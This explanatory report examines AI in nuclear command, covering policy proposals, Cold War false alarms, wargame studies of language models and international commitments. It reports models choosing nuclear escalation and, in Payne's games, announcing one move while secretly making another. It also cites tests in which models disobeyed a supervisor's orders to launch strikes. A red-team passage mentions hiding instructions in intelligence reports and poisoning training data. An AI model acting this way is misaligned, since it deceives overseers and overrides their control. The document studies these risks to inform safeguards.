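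Nobel laureates who issued a declaration on nuclear weapons also want longer decision times. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes their call for "meaningful and enhanced human control" and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. In the United States, the president alone can make that decision, so requiring a second person would change far more than limiting software would.

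Long, Hays and most participants in the 2026 meeting would allow AI into nuclear command one function at a time. The Federation of American Scientists report on that meeting suggests starting with maintenance, logistics and image sorting. It also proposes "firebreaks", under which no tool could move to a more sensitive function without a new review, new tests and new policy approval. Hays also wants systems that keep working when parts of them fail, even if more slowly, and displays that show leaders the trade-offs between several options instead of a yes-or-no choice.

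Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, describe risks that these rules don't cover. They interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Their report lists greater confidence in warning among the opportunities, but also warns that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because an adversary can corrupt the information that person relies on. An adversary could also use commercial phone data and personalised messages to find, deceive or harass the people who run nuclear forces. The United States would remain exposed to these risks even if it banned AI from its own NC3. The report recommends that Congress create a national commission on innovation in nuclear security.

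*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues for wider use of AI. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that the decision must stay with humans, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models to predict how an adversary would react. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model estimates the chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan at 68 per cent, of no response at 20 per cent, of a nuclear strike on Guam at 10 per cent and of one on Hawaii at 2 per cent. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also describes AI's main value as helping people think about escalation and bargaining.

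Peters concludes that if models predict better than humans, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But no one could find out whether they do. In his example, the chance of a nuclear response is 12 per cent. Checking that figure would take dozens of comparable crises, and there have been almost none. A commander could not tell whether 12 per cent was more accurate than 3 or 30, but might order the strike at 3 and refuse at 30. Human advisers have no better data, but they are less likely to give such a precise figure. A model that listed possible Chinese responses without numbers would keep much of the benefit.

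The specialists also differ on how urgent the issue is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) warns that several countries are speeding up the integration of AI into NC3 without a shared framework to guide it. In the same month, Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Both may be right, since a small programme can grow quickly and the institute was describing more than one country. The slower American pace helps the case-by-case approach because it leaves time to write the rules.

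The institute, a think tank, planned to deliver recommendations to senior officials by late 2026. Shanahan and Long sit on its executive committee, alongside representatives of the Pentagon and Strategic Command. This membership should make the advice more practical and easier to adopt, but it may also make the advice milder, as probably happened with the Defense Innovation Board's principles.

### A risk assessment, step by step

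The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard framework for judging, case by case, whether to admit AI into nuclear command. The Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and policy offices, Strategic Command, DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. They might have to assess a hypothetical tool that reads satellite and radar reports, adds recent intelligence and writes a three-sentence summary for the officers who must tell the president whether an attack is under way.

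The memo first lists confabulation, or false statements that a model presents with confidence. Testers would run the tool on realistic data, such as recorded launches, past false alarms and simulated attacks. They would count the missiles it invented and the caveats it omitted, because a summary that leaves out "no radar has confirmed this" can mislead even if everything in it is true.

Even if the tool makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At three summaries a day, it could still produce up to about three false reports a year. The trials would also have to use simulated attacks, since no one has sensor data from a real nuclear missile attack.

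The testers could then give one group of officers the summary along with the sensor data and another group the sensor data alone, plant errors in some of the summaries, and run the exercise against the clock at the end of a night shift. The test should measure how well the officers and the tool perform together, because a tool that is right more often than the officers could still make the team perform worse if the officers stopped looking at the sensors.

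Next, a red team (testers who play the adversary) would attack the tool by tampering with the model's training data or hiding instructions in an intelligence report the model will read. This tool would be easier to attack than a plain display of radar tracks because an adversary may be able to write some of the text it reads.

The 2025 workshop's report would also call for a comparison with simpler methods, which the tool would probably fail. Warning data are largely numerical and cover how many objects there are, where they came from, where they are heading and which sensors have detected them. Ordinary software can put these data into a fixed form just as quickly. If no radar has confirmed the launch, the radar box stays empty and everyone can see it. A language model is more useful to the branch chief with several hundred written reports a night, whose analysts have hours to correct the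 draft.

Under the memo's plan, the Nuclear Weapons Council would weigh the results alongside its other decisions on modernization. But the memo sets no pass mark and gives no one the power to refuse a tool, so a bad result would be only advice unless the council required tools to pass the assessment before proceeding. The memo also has no rule for a tool whose job changes. Suppose the officers liked the summary and asked for a fourth sentence giving the probability that the attack was real. The firebreaks proposed in 2026 would require a separate review for that sentence.

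### Would any leader hand over the decision?

Peter W. Singer, who writes on the future of war, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong danger. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Elected politicians would face an outcry, as only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

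On this view, a ban on AI launch decisions prohibits something no one was going to do. Singer would rather regulate hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut a leader's time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

Shanahan would agree that banning automated launch is the easy part, and Long calls agreements on human control the "lowest-hanging fruit". But they reply that AI can affect the decision without making it. A president may reject a machine's recommendation and still believe its account of what the radars detected. Singer's argument about the self-confidence of leaders does not apply to that case. Singer also lists misperception among his three main worries, so he and Shanahan disagree less about the danger than about whether a ban is worth the effort.

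Delegation also has a precedent in Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and its link to the leadership was down, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust the military enough to delegate authority in advance. He thinks a ruler in that position might be attracted to an AI that imitated his own judgement. Singer expects authoritarian rulers to be the least willing to delegate, while Long thinks some would be the most tempted. The Soviet case partly supports both views, because the leadership gave up the decision only if it was killed, and a human officer still had to act.

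A living leader might have a different reason to automate, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer set to launch automatically would launch anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether such a threat would work, and they do not recommend building the system.

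In a 2023 survey experiment, 800 members of the British public imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They all then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. For half of them, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and for the rest, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or aircraft in Estonia. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. Automation raised the average estimate of that probability by a further 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft there from 11 to 20 per cent.

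In 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but left out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The most relevant test involved 117 members of the British Parliament, who read all three versions. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 39 per cent under both explicit threats, so automation did not make the threat more believable to them. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the launch was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some MPs felt less certain of their estimate because no one can bargain with a computer, or thought an automated threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*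 (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a short article about the study, says that automation made the threats more credible but does not mention that this held only for the public.

The scenario also made the threat unusually strong by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system was on, and they might well suspect a bluff. The experiments therefore show a possible temptation, and a fairly weak one for politicians. A few writers want automation for defence instead. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand, because new weapons leave too little time to respond.

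If some leaders could gain from automating a launch, a ban on doing so has practical value. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international agreements to limit AI in NC3 as one response. Such agreements are hard to verify, because no state will open its command system to foreign inspectors. But a threat to launch automatically works only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that wanted to use one for blackmail would have to reveal that it was breaking the ban.

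## What evidence supports the warnings about AI and nuclear decisions?

The specialists' warnings rest mostly on professional judgement. The evidence outsiders can check comes from Cold War false alarms, games in which language models act as national leaders, and experiments on people who receive a machine's advice. None of it comes from an AI system working inside nuclear command, so each source supports only part of the case.

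### What failed in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, and none had detected a launch. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system by mistake. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

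On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no military sense, and again the sensors had detected nothing. A 46-cent chip had failed in a device that passed warnings to the command posts. The device constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. The false warning happened again three days later.

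In the Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

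Each time, the people on duty had some information the fault had not affected. In the American cases, it was the raw sensor reports. Petrov had the radars, but they could not have detected missiles until later in their flight, so he also relied on his general idea of how a war would begin.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, describes several AI tools that might reduce false alarms. One would look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. Another would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

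A fault detector would probably have caught the faulty chip in 1980, because its output was plainly erratic. Comparing heat signatures might have helped in 1983, if the designers had included sunlight on clouds among their examples. But the 1979 data came from a simulation built to look like a Soviet attack, so software trained to recognize an attack might well have confirmed the false alarm.

These three cases cannot be used to estimate how often such checks fail, because they are famous for having ended well. They also predate modern machine learning. But they show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, so it is important to keep a source of information that cannot fail in the same way.

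### How much is one alarm worth?

A calculation with invented figures shows how much that separate source matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Now suppose the sensor sounds an alarm.

Over ten billion days, a period chosen to give round numbers, there would be 10,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 9,900 of them and give about 1,000,000 false alarms. So the chance that this morning's alarm is real is 9,900 divided by 1,009,900, or about 1 per cent. The chance is this low because attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor gives far more false alarms than real ones.

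A second sensor that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently would detect 99 per cent of the 9,900 attacks, or 9,801. It would give a false alarm on only 1 in 10,000 of the days when the first sensor did, so the two would be wrong together on 100 days. If both sound, an attack is almost certainly under way. This is why US warning officers look for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that detect the missile itself.

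Then suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both the satellite and the radar. They are still separate machines, but a flaw in the model makes the radar repeat 10 per cent of the satellite's false alarms.

| Alarm | Real attacks | False alarms (rounded) | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 ÷ 1,009,900 = about 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 9,801 | 100 | 9,801 ÷ 9,901 = about 99% |
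| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms repeated | 9,801 | 100,000 | 9,801 ÷ 109,801 = about 9% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms repeated | 9,801 | 10,100 | 9,801 ÷ 19,901 = about 49% |

In each of the last three rows, the officers see two sensors that agree. They cannot tell from their screens whether the warning is 99 per cent or 9 per cent likely to be right. Even a 1 per cent rate of repetition lowers that likelihood from near-certainty to about 50 per cent.

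A flaw that small would be hard to find. The first sensor gives a false alarm only once in 27 years, so engineers would have to invent false alarms and feed them to the model. To be 95 per cent confident that the model repeats fewer than 1 per cent of false alarms, they would need to test about 300 and see it repeat none. Even then, the result would hold only if the invented false alarms resembled real ones.

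The answer also depends heavily on the daily chance of attack, which nobody knows. If a government in a crisis believes this chance has risen to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise its estimate to 91 per cent. So an AI system that misjudged an adversary's intentions could make a false alarm convincing without affecting the sensors.

### Language models as national leaders

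*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) did more than any other study to start public worry about language models in a crisis. In each run, eight invented countries, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

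Four of the models had been trained on human ratings to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any. GPT-4-Base had not had this training. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, and it generated "We have it! Let's use it" as an explanation for one of them.

GPT-3.5's 0.21 per cent works out at 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, because each game contained hundreds of actions. The finding that every model escalated is weaker than it sounds. All of them took escalatory actions at the start, but most of the increases between the beginning and end of the game were not statistically significant. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and no humans played the game for comparison.

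*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison was more likely to miss a real difference than it would have been with a larger sample.

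The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and their discussions were implausibly polite. A planner who used such a model to rehearse a meeting of real advisers would miss the disagreements. The game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear decisions.

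The most alarming results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession, even when it was losing.

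All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening in three games. In two of them, it came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an "expanded nuclear campaign" in the other, and the rule changed both to total war. In the third game, Gemini chose total war deliberately.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tool that seemed restrained in an unhurried test might therefore behave differently in a nuclear crisis, which can leave only minutes to decide. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

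The games also rewarded aggression. They had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. In reality, a country that wins after using nuclear weapons may still have lost several cities. No humans played these games either, so it is impossible to tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules.

A much larger test produced less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which country the model advised and how the question was framed. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear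 threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

Payne's study found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while another found it in under 2 per cent of answers, partly because they counted different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, so each game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would contain at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up of Payne's games, which had a live opponent, a running story and a game to win. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference.

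The finding most relevant to a working adviser is that models often gave different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean caution.

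The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so it is not necessarily a bias. Differences between languages are harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

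### Do the games say anything about real tools?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that the games have caused too much alarm. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera's team with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two simple changes. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes.

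This is a fair criticism of studies that test a model with one set of instructions and draw conclusions about models in general. But the study tested only one model, in one scenario, with ten games for each change. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, other words might increase it, and an officer in a hurry may not choose them carefully. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because restraint is not always good advice. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played the other models, largely because they learned that it would not respond.

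A more serious objection is that the armed forces mostly use AI for other jobs, as Scharre and Depp found at the Pentagon. Sorting satellite images, for example, doesn't involve choosing between surrender and a nuclear strike. A command that does use a language model adds its own instructions, documents and limits, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the bare models they tested. The developers of those models have also released newer ones since the tests.

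The reply is strongest for planning tools. Elbaum and Panter note that companies are already developing language models to help senior officials with scenarios and courses of action, which is close to what models do in the games. The problem has not obviously disappeared as models improved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes tests by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than those in the first experiment, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. The unpredictability that worried researchers in 2024 also appeared in the 2026 benchmark.

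The objection mostly succeeds for tools that only summarise or sort information. The games give a command good reason to test its planning tool repeatedly, with different wording and under time pressure, before anyone relies on it. We cannot infer from them how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we do not know whether experts would have threatened nuclear use less often or given the same answer five times in a row.

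### Would a person catch the mistake?

The games leave out the person who reads the advice. If officers reliably rejected bad recommendations, a model's odd behaviour would matter much less. Real accidents offer mixed evidence on whether they would. In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units normally relied on the automatic settings. But when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin.

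Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

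People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting, and a short introductory course could be worse than none. But the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias.

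*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

The low figures for wrong advice are a little misleading because they include trials in which the AI was right. Using only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow the advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. The cadets' result is still encouraging, but 8 per cent would be a high failure rate for the last check before a nuclear decision.

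Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study could not prove it, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had seen more of AI. The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). The researchers see this as well-placed confidence, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more likely to be right. Outside the experiment, relying on the label would be sensible only if advisers described as tested did give better advice.

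Neither experiment closely resembles a night shift in a warning centre. Participants faced no real consequences, and they could usually check the aircraft against a picture, whereas an officer reading an AI summary may have no quick way to check it. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The cadets were about 23 and not yet officers. Neither study tested intelligence analysts, who might do better because their job involves questioning sources, or worse because they read hundreds of reports a night.

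### What secret tests might show

Governments may have much more evidence than has been published. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Defense Department was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Classified tests could use the actual tool, with its real instructions and data, instead of a commercial model alone. Governments could also run the kind of trials the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends with serving officers and analysts, using decades of sensor recordings that include false alarms never made public.

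Such tests might show that a carefully configured tool with trained users makes few mistakes, and that the public studies therefore exaggerate the danger. They might equally reveal problems that only someone with access to the warning system can find, such as two supposedly independent sensors whose data now pass through the same model. The public learned of the 1983 alarm only in the 1990s, and an AI error caught in time today could stay secret just as long.

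Outsiders have no good way to tell whether to trust an official who says that classified testing has settled the matter. A defence ministry could publish some results without helping an enemy much. It could say whether its sensors share software, how many trials it ran, and how often its officers accepted a false report, without revealing what any sensor can see.

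## Which nuclear recommendations have become commitments?

Of the nuclear specialists' recommendations, governments have formally taken up the requirement that humans control the use of nuclear weapons far more than any other. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed it in some official form. None has put it in a treaty, and the most specific American rule ended after nineteen months. The states' wording also varies enough to change what the commitment forbids.

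### From a working paper to a summit

In July 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint paper to the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the work that precedes it, such as reading sensor data and drafting options.

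*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes several later versions. In its October 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions. In 2024 a summit on military AI produced a Blueprint for Action with a similar line. Pakistan and the three Western powers endorsed that document.

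The United States wanted to include the promise in a political declaration on military AI that it was asking other countries to support in 2023. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons objected in private that the promise might seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it, and the updated declaration left it out.

China joined in on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly quoted these words a year later in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Their wording is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers the decision but not the information on which the decision depends.

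None of these texts is a treaty, so a later leader could abandon them without breaking a ratified agreement. International law sometimes holds a state to its public statements. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had to honour its announcements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. But France had promised to stop one activity that its neighbours could detect. The 2022 paper leaves each government to decide which actions are "critical", so a court would struggle to identify a breach even if it found an obligation.

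### The American rule and its withdrawal

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of 24 October 2024, came with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework prohibited agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The posture review had already described keeping a human in the loop for these actions as policy, but the framework made removing the human a prohibited use of AI.

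The clause required a person somewhere between the software and each critical step. A warning system that sent its assessment of an attack straight to the president's screen, without needing an officer to pass it on, would have broken the rule, but one that gave an officer ten seconds to press a "confirm" button probably would not have. The framework did not specify how much time the person must have, how many people must take part or what they must understand.

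The same list barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. Shanahan's disclosure rule would go further, but part of what he recommended in 2025 was already required.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, because Biden's memorandum ordered it. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The nearest substitute is its concern for the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" through whom authority runs. A government lawyer could argue from this definition that software can never hold launch authority. That argument would not cover the other half of the old clause, because each individual in the chain could still rely entirely on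 what a machine reported.

A secret nuclear rule may exist. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. If the annex repeats the old prohibition, it binds the people who run NC3, but outsiders cannot know that it does. A secret rule also does little to reassure other governments, which was a large part of the reason for announcing one.

Some public rules remain, such as Congress's statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. A president cannot rescind a statute, but this one only states a policy. It gives no official a veto and cuts off no money, and its wording covers carrying out the president's decisions, not using AI to inform them. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned spending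 on nuclear launches by autonomous systems outside meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

Software that only assesses an attack is not a weapon system, so it falls outside both the senior review in Directive 3000.09 and the waiver notices required by the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Directive 3150.02, an older Pentagon directive on nuclear weapons surety, calls for positive measures against any launch that a competent authority has not ordered. That would rule out an AI system that launched weapons on its own, though perhaps not one that a president had deliberately switched on.

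France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, contains the most recent clear American commitment to human control and involvement, which the three states "reiterate". The Trump administration thus endorsed the broad wording of 2022, including "informing", seven months before it rescinded the domestic rule that enforced that wording. Nothing in the public memorandum contradicts the speech, but an officer who objected to a new warning tool would now have to cite a diplomatic statement instead of a prohibition.

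### What China and Russia have said

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's own account of the Lima meeting, which Su and colleagues cite, records the affirmation. China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which should reduce the pressure for a quick decision. Yet Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's rocket force, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The US government has claimed that China may be moving towards launching on warning. If that is right, the reliability of China's warning software, which the Lima wording does not cover, matters much more than it used to.

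Russia has made no comparable promise and has taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear command, although its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The doctrine also lists data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, so an error in the warning system could affect whether that condition appears to be met.

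The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, came closest to a pledge. He told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology. That reason is technical, and better software could remove it. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Western studies nevertheless find that most Russian experts want humans to stay at the centre of nuclear decisions, which seems to match the military's near-term thinking.

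### How countries voted

In 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines confirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly can only recommend these measures, even though the resolution uses the word "demands".

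The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), published by RSIS in Singapore, notes that no nuclear power supported the resolution but still considers it a useful platform for further talks.

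The three Western powers voted against a resolution calling for human control, although they reaffirmed that principle in the speech explaining their vote. They said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They may also have disliked its scope, though they did not give this as a reason. The resolution covers whole command systems and asks governments to explain how they put human control into practice.

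Other delegations explained their positions the following week, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India announced that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, a month after Su and colleagues had found no clear official Indian position. It still abstained, arguing that states did not yet agree on the basic concepts and should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

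Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win agreement, and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway. A stricter text might have lost some of the 118 supporters, but it could hardly have won less support from the states with nuclear weapons.

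The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was a chance to get a promise from all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. Early drafts of the final document included a passage on AI in nuclear command. Only Russia opposed it, according to InDepthNews, and it was dropped from the text. The conference then failed to agree on any document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran. Because the AI passage had already been dropped, a compromise on Iran would not have saved it. The next review conference is in 2031.

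On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. The treaty binds only its members, who have already given up nuclear weapons. But the appeal suggests that countries now worry less that calling for human control would legitimise nuclear use. Zimbabwe addressed that worry in 2025 by saying that its vote for human control did not approve any use of nuclear weapons.

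| Text | What humans should control | Force | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political promise | All three repeated it in October 2025 |
| Framework under National Security Memorandum 25, 2024 | The same actions | Prohibition for US agencies | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise | The General Assembly took note of it in 2025 |
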